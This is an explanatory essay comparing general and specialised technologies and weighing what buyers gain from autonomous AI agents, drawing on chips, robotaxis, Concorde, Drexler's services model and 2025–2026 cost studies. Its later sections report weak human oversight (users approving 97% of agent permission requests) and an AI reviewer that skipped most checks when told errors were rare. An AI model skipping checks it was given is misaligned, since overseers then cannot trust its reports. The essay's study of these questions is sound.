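The annual improvement in microprocessors eventually slowed, and some computing work moved back to specialised hardware. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) explains why. It cites an estimate that processors have become about 400,000 times faster since 1971, when Intel began selling the 4004. Sales of faster machines paid for the next improvement, which attracted more customers. While this cycle lasted, designing a chip for one kind of calculation seldom made sense.

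A general processor has to do many kinds of calculation reasonably well, so it is not ideal for any of them. A graphics processor, or GPU, first designed to draw the images in video games, runs at about a third of the speed but does roughly a hundred times as many calculations at once. That helps a lot when a job divides into parts that can run at the same time, follows a regular pattern, seldom has to fetch data from memory, and can tolerate some rounding, but it helps very little otherwise.

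Whether to specialise is mostly a question of how long the advantage will last. Suppose a specialised chip starts out *s* times faster than a general one, and general chips improve by a fraction *r* each year. If the owner keeps the specialised chip without replacing it, general chips catch up after

years = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *r*)

General-purpose processors improved by 48% a year at their fastest, but by 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. A specialized chip's twofold advantage over them lasts less than two years at the faster rate and nine years at the slower one.

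Thompson and Spanuth's model adds the cost of designing the chip. They estimated that in 2018 making a specialised chip cost about $80 million with the latest manufacturing technology, or $30 million with an older generation. The manufacturer has to spread that cost over the chips it sells. Their results appear here next to the catch-up times from the formula.

| Initial advantage | Yearly improvement in general chips | Years until general chips catch up | Chips needed to justify specialising |
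|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 48% | 12 | 83,000 |
| 100 times faster | 8% | 60 | 15,000 |
| 2 times faster | 48% | 1.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 times faster | 8% | 9 | 81,000 |

The slowdown mattered most for chips with a small speed advantage. A chip that was only twice as fast needed a million buyers before the slowdown and about a twelfth as many afterward.

Gamers, cryptocurrency miners and the military were among the early buyers of specialised chips because they would pay almost any price for speed. Large technology companies followed, including Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba, because they run the same calculations on an enormous scale. Many others still use general processors, partly because database calculations don't suit specialised hardware. Scientists with rare calculations need too few chips to justify the cost of designing one, and thousands of small users who might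 share the cost have no easy way to organise. Cloud companies can get around that last problem by paying for a chip and renting it out.

This is the clearest win for narrow machines among the six, but general ones did not disappear, because a specialised chip usually needs a general processor to control it. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), listed two new versions of the company's specialised AI chip, Nvidia's latest AI chips, and a new general processor that he said gave 30% better performance per dollar than competing products.

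Much of the demand for specialised chips now comes from companies that train and run foundation models, which are about as general as software gets. Because narrow hardware has made general software affordable, the lesson from chips applies to narrow and general AI systems only by analogy. It is also conditional, since specialised products do well when many customers want the same thing and the general alternative is improving slowly.

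### Driverless vehicles

Driverless vehicles in the United States owe a good deal to military demand. In a law for the 2001 fiscal year, Congress set the armed forces a goal that a third of their operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The law referred to "remotely controlled" technology, so vehicles driven by soldiers over a radio link could have met the goal. In 2003, DARPA, formerly ARPA, decided to offer a prize for vehicles that drove themselves, according to its report to Congress (DARPA, 2006).

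The first race took place in the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004, with $1 million for the fastest vehicle to finish a 142-mile course within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best covered about seven miles. One hit a fence, and another went into reverse when it met sagebrush. DARPA announced a second race a day later (DARPA, 2014).

DARPA offered $2 million for its second race, and 195 teams applied. On 8 October 2005, five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. A third race, in 2007, used an urban course.

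The $2 million prize was a small part of what the work cost, and teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract. DARPA reports that the 43 semi-finalist teams included more than 1,000 people who had given up much of their own time, and that they worked over twelve hours a day at the qualifying event. The prize does not explain that effort, since only one team could win it. Curiosity, the wish to win, and whatever the teams' sponsors expected probably explain most of it.

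The armed forces fell far short of their goal for 2015. The first large market was in taxis. In 2009 Google started a driverless car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It later turned the project into Waymo, a separate company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020.

The laser's inventors were unsure who would buy it, but driverless taxis had obvious customers because people were already paying for rides. In the formula for expected profit, V was large and fairly easy to estimate, and the uncertainty was all in P, the chance of making the technology work. It took fifteen years to get from the 2005 race to the Phoenix service, and Alphabet paid for most of those years out of its advertising profits.

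Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides during 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In California, where the regulator publishes monthly figures, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) lists 1,528,823 rides in September, about 50% more than a year earlier. The total for July to September, however, was 3% lower than for the previous three months.

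It is much less clear whether those customers cover the cost. In *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, Hong (2026) reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, earned $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $2.05 billion. The division includes several other businesses, so Waymo's own loss could be much smaller. In *Waymo*, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put Waymo's annualized revenue at $355 million in February 2026. At 400,000 rides a week, that is roughly $17 a ride.

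Driverless cars still have costs that fares must cover. Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California between July and September had no rider aboard. Human taxi drivers also drive around empty, but Waymo's share had risen from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Although its cars are highly autonomous, Waymo also pays remote staff to stand by. They helped cars 161,824 times between July and September, about four times for every hundred rides.

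Investors are betting that the costs will fall. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) had reported that $13 billion would come from Alphabet, so outside investors probably supplied a minority of the money. In October, Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first loan. As Hong notes, the lenders included Blackstone and PIMCO, which have little reason to lend out of curiosity. Other companies gave up before getting this far. General Motors wound down its robotaxi company, Cruise, and the Ford-backed Argo AI also closed.

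Driverless taxis are the only one of the six cases in which a machine replaced a person's decisions over a whole job. Passengers have accepted this readily, but as far as anyone outside Alphabet can tell, they have not yet paid enough to make the business self-supporting.

### Concorde

In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, although no airline had ordered one. Both governments wanted to keep their aircraft industries from falling behind the Americans, and British ministers also hoped the project would help Britain join the European Economic Community. The engineers wanted to build the plane because they found the project extraordinary.

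Britain and France expected Concorde's development to cost between £150 million and £170 million. By the time it entered service in January 1976, the cost had passed £1 billion, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. Britain's new Labour government had tried to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty had no clause allowing either country to leave.

For a while there seemed to be buyers. Airlines took out options on more than seventy aircraft, partly because none of them wanted to be left with slower planes than a competitor. Boeing designed the 747 with a raised cockpit so that airlines could load freight through the nose once supersonic planes had taken the passengers.

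Airlines had taken options on Concorde, which cost much less than buying the planes. In January 1973 Pan Am and TWA decided not to buy, and most of the others followed. Concorde carried about a hundred people and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a 747 carrying around four times as many. Oil prices rose steeply later that year. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which ruled out many of the most valuable routes. Only British Airways and Air France took any, 14 between them, and both were owned by the governments that had paid for the plane.

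There was some demand for Concorde. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on the plane by charging very high fares, but it did not have to repay the development cost. British Airways and Air France kept flying Concorde until 2003.

Concorde shows that a costly machine can be built without commercial demand. The British and French governments paid for it from the first drawing to regular service, mostly for prestige and industrial policy. But they couldn't sustain its development. The manufacturers planned a version with a longer range and quieter engines but never built it because they didn't get more orders, whereas the 747 had customers and went through several generations.

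### The answers side by side

| Case | Who paid first | Was there a buyer? | Did the general or autonomous version win? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | US military agencies and company laboratories | No, though people had many uses in mind | No narrow rival existed | Cheap to attempt, and scientists had freedom to try |
| Microprocessor | Busicom | Yes, for a calculator | Yes | One programmable design cost less than many special ones |
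| Word processor against personal computer | Offices bought the first; hobbyists bought the second | Yes, for the narrow machine | Yes | One machine ran many programs, and its price kept falling |
| Specialised chips | Gamers, miners and the military | Yes | No, for large and regular jobs | General chips improved more slowly |
| Driverless taxi | DARPA and volunteers, then Alphabet | Yes, people who already took taxis | Gaining riders, but probably not yet profitable | Driving was hard to automate |
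| Concorde | The British and French governments | Very few | No, the ordinary jet won | Cost per passenger |

The table gives little support to the idea that only curious people build general-purpose machines. The laser came closest to being built out of curiosity alone, but even that took $50,000 from a company. Curiosity also mattered in the desert races, where participants used their free time to get the cars across the desert, but getting the cars into cities took a very rich company.

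The microprocessor and the personal computer are the most relevant precedents for general AI agents. In both cases, customers asked for a narrow product and ended up with a general one because it was cheaper. That is a reason not to infer much from a lack of requests for general agents. The specialised chips are evidence in favour of narrow AI, and its supporters could reasonably argue that AI will also become more specialised if foundation models stop improving quickly.

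The cases provide very little evidence about autonomy. Only the driverless taxi is relevant, and its passengers choose between a machine and a human driver. The airlines and offices in the other cases did not have to decide whether to let a machine act without approval.

These cases call for a good deal of caution because they were hand-picked. People write histories of the laser and the microprocessor because they succeeded, and few write about the general-purpose machines that a company abandoned after two years. Concorde was a failure, but unlike most failures it is famous and flew for 27 years. The cases also aren't independent of each other. The microprocessor made the personal computer possible, and specialised chips later took work from the same line of processors, so half of the table belongs to a single history of computing.

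A fairer test would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every project ARPA funded in 1959 or all 195 teams that applied for the 2005 race, and follow each entry to the end. It would probably include many more machines, both narrow and general, that found no buyer, and the proportions might change.

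## Can many narrow systems do the work of one general agent?

Eric Drexler has made the fullest argument that many narrow systems can do the work of one general agent. Drexler thought people pictured advanced AI as a machine with its own goals because the only general intelligence they knew was human. In his 2019 report, he looked instead at how laboratories already produce AI systems and asked where that process would lead if it continued long enough.

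### AI as a set of services

Laboratories mostly produce systems that each do one job. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's 210-page report, described such a system as a service, meaning that it does some task within limits on its time and resources. The task can be very hard. In a 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a translation system that knew more than any person about history, chemistry and human motives, since all of that helps in translating books. By the definitions used here, it would still be a narrow system because it would only translate text.

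To make a service, researchers choose a problem, decide what kinds of solution to search through, define a measure of success, and run a procedure that finds a system with a high score. Machines can take over these tasks too. In the talk, Drexler gave examples of systems that designed neural networks better than human designers could, and systems that beat people at choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns. As machines do more of this work, AI research speeds up and produces better machines for doing research, without any single system having to rewrite itself.

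Eventually one of the services on offer is developing new services, so a customer can order a system for a job that nobody has automated. Drexler called the result Comprehensive AI Services, and said that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI). The whole collection can do any task, though no single service in it can.

Agents are one kind of product in the collection. Drexler counted driverless cars as agents and expected many more like them, each with a limited job. He took military planning as a harder case. Tactics need machine speed, so agents would probably carry them out, but strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to choose. He expected planning systems to offer commanders several good options with different trade-offs, because people in charge don't want to give up their power or have a machine guess what they want.

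### Why build the general agent at all?

In the chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler rejected two reasons people give for thinking that someone is bound to build an AGI agent. He used the term to mean a single system that can do anything, modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. The first reason is that self-improving AI might turn into such an agent almost unavoidably, but Drexler argued that automated research does not need an agent. The second is that the agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. He thought customers could get everything they wanted from services instead.

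In the same chapter, Drexler wrote that scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations would encourage people to develop open-ended, human-like agents. He added that the more powerful drives of military competition, economic competition and improving human welfare "do not in themselves ...". Buyers care about what a system does, how reliably it does it, and how much time and money it takes to get. No single job needs every ability, and being able to prove theorems, for example, would not make a car better at driving.

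Drexler still thought AGI would probably arrive unless someone actively prevented it, because so many people want it. Services that can build any AI system would also make AGI easier to build.

Drexler's argument gives less support to narrow tools than it might seem to. He was arguing against an open-ended, self-modifying agent, and the services he describes can be both broad and autonomous. A coding agent that fixes one bug and then stops is a service by his definition, but most people would now also call it a general autonomous agent. So even if he is right that customers have no use for a machine with unlimited goals, they might still pay a great deal for general agents with limited ones.

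### The case for specialising

Physical machines are a good reason to take the services picture seriously. In *Book Review*, a review of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) pointed out that the human body can run, lift and fight, while the car, the crane and the gun are separate machines. Evolution had to fit all three abilities into one body, but engineers could build a separate machine for each, and each machine is far better at its job than a body is. Alexander was otherwise unsure who was right.

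Separate systems are also easier to test. A developer can try an invoice reader on ten thousand invoices and learn roughly how often it fails, but nobody can try a general agent on everything people might ask of it. Drexler added that developers can reuse a component they have already tested, and can have independent systems check one another's work. Responsibility is clearer as well. If the invoice reader gets a figure wrong, the buyer knows which part failed and who supplied it. If one agent read the invoice, approved it and paid it, somebody has to check the whole job to find the mistake.

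The best-known argument about the cost of running these systems is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from researchers at NVIDIA, the chip company. Belcak and colleagues observe that an agent may call a language model hundreds of times in one job, and that most of the calls are repetitive. A typical call asks the model to fill in the details another program needs before it can run, in exactly the right format. The agent's makers pay for a model with broad abilities, then write long instructions to restrict it to this narrow task.

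Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They estimate that serving a seven-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. To switch an agent to small models, its owner records its model calls, removes private data, sorts the calls into recurring kinds, and trains a small model on each kind. Ten thousand to a hundred thousand examples are usually enough, and the training takes a few hours on graphics chips.

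The researchers examined three open-source agents and estimated that specialised small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on what each agent needs its model to do. They did not swap the models and measure the results, so the percentages are only reasonable guesses.

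The paper comes from NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the answer. Several of the small models the paper praises are NVIDIA's, as is the software it recommends for serving them. It is less clear whether NVIDIA would gain from a shift to small models, because it also sells the chips that run the large ones. Cheaper agents could reduce the number of chips needed for each task, but they could also lead people to run many more tasks.

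Belcak and colleagues acknowledge one unresolved objection, that a specialised model may sit idle. As an invented example, suppose a server for a small model costs $1 an hour, one for a large model costs $10, and each can answer 1,000 calls an hour. At full load, the small model costs a tenth as much per call. But if it handles only one kind of call and is busy 5% of the time, each call costs 2 cents. The large model takes every kind of call, so it might be busy 60% of the time, at about 1.7 cents a call. The small model is then no longer cheaper, and the company still has to pay somebody to look after the extra server.

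### One model, many tasks

Companies have adapted a few foundation models to one task after another, at a small fraction of the cost of training the original models. Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, when it was natural to imagine a separate training run for each task in the economy, with the cheapest tasks automated first. That approach is extremely wasteful if a good model is expensive to train.

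Drexler himself had described the principle in a chapter on driverless cars. A manufacturer can pool the experience of a thousand cars to train one system centrally, so each car bears a thousandth of the cost. His example spreads the cost over many copies of a system that does one job, while foundation models also spread it over many different jobs.

An example with invented figures gives a sense of the scale. A narrow system costs $2 million for each task. A general model costs $1 billion once, plus $0.1 million to adapt it to each task. For *N* tasks, in millions of dollars:

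narrow systems = 2*N*

general model = 1,000 + 0.1*N*

The two are equal when 1.9*N* = 1,000, or at about 526 tasks.

| Number of tasks | Narrow systems | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 million | $1.01 billion |
| 526 | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 5,000 | $10 billion | $1.5 billion |

An economy has far more than 526 tasks, and a single large company may well have that many. Many of them are too rare to justify spending $2 million but easily worth $100,000, so nobody would automate them under the narrow approach.

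Running costs, however, favor narrow systems. Suppose a narrow system saves one cent per use compared with the general model. Once the billion dollars for the general model has been spent, handling one more task costs $2 million up front with a narrow system and $0.1 million with the general model. The narrow system is therefore cheaper overall if people use it more than 190 million times, or about 520,000 times a day for a year. Spam filtering would easily pass that threshold, but checking one insurance company's contracts would not.

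Based on these figures, general models would handle the many rare tasks and narrow systems would handle a few very common ones. But the 190 million figure depends heavily on two of the assumptions, both of them doubtful.

The saving may not last. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares what OpenAI charged for text sent to its models, priced per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-3 cost $60 in 2020 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the company's budget model, cost $1 in July 2026, so the price roughly halved every year. For a task with 95 million uses a year, a steady saving of one cent per use would pay back the narrow system's $1.9 million cost in two years. If the saving also halved every year, it would be $950,000 in the first year, $475,000 in the second and so on, and would never quite cover that cost. Specialised computer chips had the same difficulty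 while general processors were improving quickly.

The narrow system may also cost much less than $2 million, because a company can now adapt a small model that someone else has released, or train one on a larger model's answers, instead of building one from nothing. If that costs $0.2 million, the extra cost over adapting the general model is only $0.1 million, and the narrow system becomes cheaper overall after 10 million uses instead of 190 million. This makes narrow systems practical for many more tasks. But the method Belcak and colleagues recommend begins with records of a large model doing the job, so even these narrow systems depend on the few companies that can afford to train a foundation model.

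After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Drexler accepted part of this. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single kind of model could translate, summarise and write code. He thought this generality made specialising easier, because a company could adapt a broad model to a focused job. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than a group of task-focused ones. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable.

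### Who chooses the services?

A collection of services does nothing until someone decides which to use, in what order, and what to do when one of them fails. Richard Ngo, who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, thought this was its weak point. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that combining services to do a new task well takes a broad understanding of the world. An AI system that did the combining would have to make complex plans and oversee them for a long time, so it could easily be a goal-directed agent itself.

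Ngo also doubted that all work divides neatly. While writing an essay about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and he kept revising that impression. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. And if many services need the same abilities, it is probably cheaper to build those abilities once, in one system.

Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the system in charge could also consist of limited services. That is possible in principle, but such a system might not work as well as a unified one. Shah expected services to come first, and unified systems to replace them task by task as data and computing power grew. In his summary of Drexler's report, he noted that researchers in computer vision and language processing had got better results by training one system on the whole task than by joining separately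 designed parts. Drexler replied that a unified agent only looks simpler, because the same machinery is hidden inside it.

In the talk, Drexler also doubted that training one system on everything made sense, asking what reward could teach a machine organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to move a tennis-playing robot, and why anyone would think of these as one task. Training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text has since taught it both the chemistry and the Greek, though not how to move the robot. This favours Shah's view of what a single model can learn, but it does not settle whether a single model should do all the work.

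Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Shah's summary, asked why, if planning is one of the services, somebody wouldn't connect a planner to a program that carries out plans, connect both to the internet, and have a general agent. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call this an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards a long-term goal, and what it did would depend on what its user asked for.

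That may be a fair answer about safety, but it amounts to a concession about what people will build, because Dai's recipe produces an autonomous agent in the ordinary commercial sense. The recipe also describes today's coding agents fairly well. In the review, Alexander had a similar doubt about demand. He thought that if a service that only suggests plans is less effective than an agent that can carry them out, people will feel some pressure to build the agent, and he did not understand why Drexler disagreed.

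Belcak and colleagues describe two ways of arranging the parts. In one, a language model decides at each step which program or smaller model to call, and they suggest using a large model for this. In the other, ordinary code runs the steps in a fixed order, and every model can be small and specialised. The second arrangement suits a job like paying invoices, where somebody can write down the steps in advance. It fails when the next step depends on the result of the last one, as in finding the cause of a software fault. Narrow systems can do many of the steps in that job, but something with broader abilities has to choose them.

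### How companies divided the work in 2026

As the arithmetic predicts, some narrow models do very common jobs. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new chip for running models, gives two examples. The report promotes the chip, but the jobs are real. A guard model sorts each message to a chatbot into one of a fixed set of categories, such as safe or unsafe. A draft model guesses the next few words that one particular large model will produce, so that the large model can confirm them quickly instead of generating them one at a time. Both run on a huge volume of traffic, and neither has to do anything else.

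For most other work, companies seem to have been slow to move away from large models. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a program that picks a model for each request. It reports that a dozen enterprise teams interviewed for the paper defaulted to large, well-known models and overspent. In tests on requests that needed outside software, the program cost 34% less than sending everything to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat. The paper also found that a model with a lower price can cost more overall because it writes longer answers.

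*AgentRouter* (2026) reports bigger savings from choosing a model for each step of an agent's job. According to the paper, 55% to 70% of the steps in the business agents the team has run don't need a leading model. Across 2,400 test jobs, the router cut costs by 72% and lost less than 3% in quality. The paper's introductory example is a seven-step job that costs 42 cents with a large model and 18 cents when a small one takes four of the steps at 3 cents each. The 18-cent figure deserves some caution, because it is possible only if the four easy steps originally cost far more than the three hard ones. If all seven steps had cost the same, the new total would be 30 cents.

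Kaliaperumal found a much smaller saving, only 5%, from using the cheapest model that scored within a point of the best on each of fourteen benchmarks, because the best model usually won by a wide margin. The two results are compatible. Kaliaperumal chose one model for each benchmark, and many of the benchmarks were hard, while *AgentRouter* divides a job into steps, many of which are trivial.

Coding is harder for small models because a job can take many steps, and one bad decision may spoil the rest. A common approach is a cascade, which gives the job to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one if the cheap one fails. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) examines whether small models have improved enough to make this practical for software engineering. It cites a survey of 70 open models that found that they increasingly match larger ones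 at coding. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), also a survey, recommends using small models by default for most agent work and keeping large ones for the hardest cases.

However, small models are not necessarily narrow, and much of this routing goes to cheap general models. GPT-5.6 Luna costs a fifth as much per token as GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's flagship eleven weeks earlier. Kaliaperumal compared them on the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. Luna won 9 and lost 14, but it won 7 of the 10 that measured agentic and professional work. Its worst result was on remembering details from very long documents, where it scored 41% against GPT-5.5's 82%. Luna can write code, summarise a contract and plan a trip, and it is cheap because it is small and new rather than specialised.

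The main competitor to a large general model in 2026 is often a smaller general model, though narrow systems are ahead in a few places with enormous traffic. The routers in *AgentRouter* and *Switchcraft* keep the agent and make its steps cheaper, so giving it a long job costs less.

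## What does a buyer gain when an AI system acts on its own?

A good tool already gives a person the route, the draft or the diagnosis, but the person still has to decide whether to use it and then carry out the decision. Employers pay for the time this takes, and an agent saves some of it. The agent also makes mistakes that the person might have caught, so a buyer has to weigh the savings against the cost of those mistakes.

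### The slow human step

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect people to move beyond tools to agents. Agents do more for the money because they don't wait for people, and they become more capable because being able to act helps them learn.

The first gain is speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. Suppose a job takes an hour, with 50 minutes of work a machine could do and 10 minutes of decisions by a person. If the machine does its part ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes, and the person accounts for two-thirds of that time. If the machine is a hundred times faster, the job takes ten and a half minutes, ten of which are the person's. An even faster machine could save at most another 30 seconds, so the only way to make the job much faster is to remove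 the person.

Branwen's example was high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, even a program that decides instantly can at most double the overall speed. People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because the human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

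Most of the essay's evidence dates from before 2020, but programmers' use of coding agents has since tested its argument fairly directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The company then paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one of the permission requests with one for a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already seen fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

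In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most subscribers. It reports that business customers who use the check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). That figure probably overstates the benefit, since the most enthusiastic programmers may have switched first, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. The figure also comes from the company that sells the product. Still, a person who approves nearly everything adds delay and little safety, as Branwen expected.

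People still check on AI agents, however. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed for whole jobs, and engineers at Adobe and the robotics company Nuro review the finished work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

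Review now comes mostly at the end, and it still takes time. *GDPval*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. On a sample of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the job and 109 minutes to assess a finished version. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did the job in about four and a half minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that a buyer who reviews every output this way can get the work done at most about 3.6 times faster than an expert working alone, even if the model makes no mistakes. Without the review, the work would go 90 times faster.

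### Learning by acting

Branwen's second reason is that being able to act makes a system more capable. It can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to try next. For example, a program trained to recognise animals on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat gains little from another dog, but it will improve quickly if it can request cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then passed the best humans by playing against itself, because that took it into positions no human game had contained.

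Branwen also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and Branwen acknowledged that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train.

Large language models don't fit this argument neatly, because they learned most of what they know from text they had no part in choosing, and companies turned them into agents afterwards. But acting does seem to improve what they produce. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to turn each document it made into images and look at them before handing it in. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and the rate at which graders preferred its work to the human expert's rose by five percentage points. The researchers also made other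 changes to the set-up, so the inspections may not account for the whole gain.

Many of Branwen's examples, though, do not involve the autonomy that a buyer would pay for. When a translation program chooses which words to focus on, a person still decides what to do with the translation. A program that picks its own training examples does so before anyone buys it. Branwen's argument is strongest for systems such as coding agents, which have to act to learn what to do next. If a person has to approve every step, the agent learns and works more slowly.

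### How reliable does an agent have to be?

A buyer can compare the two options with a little arithmetic. Let T be the cost of having a person do the job with a tool:

T = human time × wage + computing

An agent costs its own computing, plus the time someone spends reviewing the result, plus the cost of failures:

agent cost = computing + review time × wage + (1 − p) × (T + L)

Here p is the agent's success rate and L is the loss from a failure. The last part assumes that after a failure the buyer pays a person to do the job with a tool after all, and also bears whatever damage the agent did. The two options cost the same at the break-even reliability, p*:

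p* = 1 − (T − computing − review) / (T + L)

Computing and review in this formula are the agent's. Suppose a person on $60 an hour needs an hour and $1 of computing, so T is $61. The agent uses $10 of computing, and the person spends ten minutes, worth $10, on review. A success then saves the buyer $41. (These figures are invented, and only the ratios between them matter.)

| Loss from one failure (L) | Break-even reliability (p*) |
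|---|---|
| $0 | 33% |
| $100 | 75% |
| $1,000 | 96% |
| $10,000 | 99.6% |

A buyer can tolerate an agent that fails two times in three if a failure wastes only the attempt, but an agent that fails once in twenty is too unreliable if each failure costs $1,000.

Patwardhan and colleagues used nearly the same formula with measured costs, but compared the model with an expert working without AI and set L at zero. The expert's work cost $361 a task and the review $86, so a model breaks even if reviewers accept about 24% of its work. GPT-4o, an older model, beat the expert on 12.5% of tasks and would have made the job more expensive. GPT-5 won on 39% and would have cut the cost by about 15%. In later results on the same test, the best model won or tied on about 74% of tasks. At that rate, a job would cost roughly $181, half the original cost, and the review would account for nearly half of that.

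The researchers acknowledged that leaving out L, the cost of mistakes, matters. When other experts graded GPT-5's failures, they called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Those failures made up nearly two in every hundred tasks. GPT-5 saved about $54 a task, so the saving would disappear if all of those mistakes got past the reviewer and cost more than about $3,000 each.

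Review can make a less reliable agent worth using. If review catches 90% of failures before they do harm, the average loss per failure falls from $1,000 to $100, and the break-even reliability drops from 96% to 75%. Review is worth less as the agent improves, because there are fewer failures to catch. In this example it saves an average of $900 per failure, so spending $10 to review each job is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than about once in ninety jobs.

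To stop reviewing, the buyer has to know the failure rate, and measuring it takes a lot of checking. Lijo took a case in which an undetected error takes ten hours to fix and calculated that checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain one. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, somebody has to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. Guessing the rate instead is risky. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, it caught every error. When they put the rate at 3%, it skipped most of the checks, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. Human reviewers may behave differently, though the 97% approval rate among programmers suggests they might not.

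A buyer can accept a less reliable agent on a longer job. Suppose a person with a tool would take ten hours, at a total cost of $610, and an agent needs $50 of computing and an hour's review. With L still at $1,000, the break-even reliability is only 69%, because a success now saves $500. But models are also worse at long jobs. In GDPval, their win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours and fell steadily after that.

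Better tools for people raise the success rate an agent needs to break even. If the person in the first example can finish in 40 minutes, T falls to $41 and the break-even rate rises from 33% to 49% when a failure causes no loss, and from 96% to 98% when it causes a $1,000 loss. T does seem to have fallen for programmers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Lijo notes that by late 2025 the developers who returned for a second study were 18% faster with it, though METR warned that the people and tasks in that study were not a fair sample. But the same models improve both tools and agents, so their progress doesn't clearly favour either.

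The formula is biased against agents in one respect, because it assumes that a person with a tool never fails. In an experiment on consultants, which Lijo also re-examined, researchers deliberately chose a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 60% of those who had GPT-4 and some advice on using it. The second group finished 11.5 minutes sooner, so the tool saved them time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

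If the person in the first example also fails 5% of the time, with the same consequences, the break-even success rate with a $1,000 loss drops from 96% to about 91%. As L grows, the saving in wages matters less and p* gets closer to the person's own success rate, so when a mistake would be ruinous, a sensible buyer ignores the price and picks whichever of the two fails less often.

### Coding, customer service and medicine

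Coding suits agents because most failures do little damage. A failed test shows within minutes that a repair didn't work, and programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change. L is therefore small for most jobs, and an agent can be worth using even if it often fails. Anthropic found in February 2026 that software work made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through its public programming interface, and that only 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible. These figures cover one company's traffic, and counting single actions gives extra weight to coding, where a job takes many of them. Even so, they are consistent with buyers using agents more where L is small. Anthropic also advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which fits the same reasoning because a mistake there can be very expensive.

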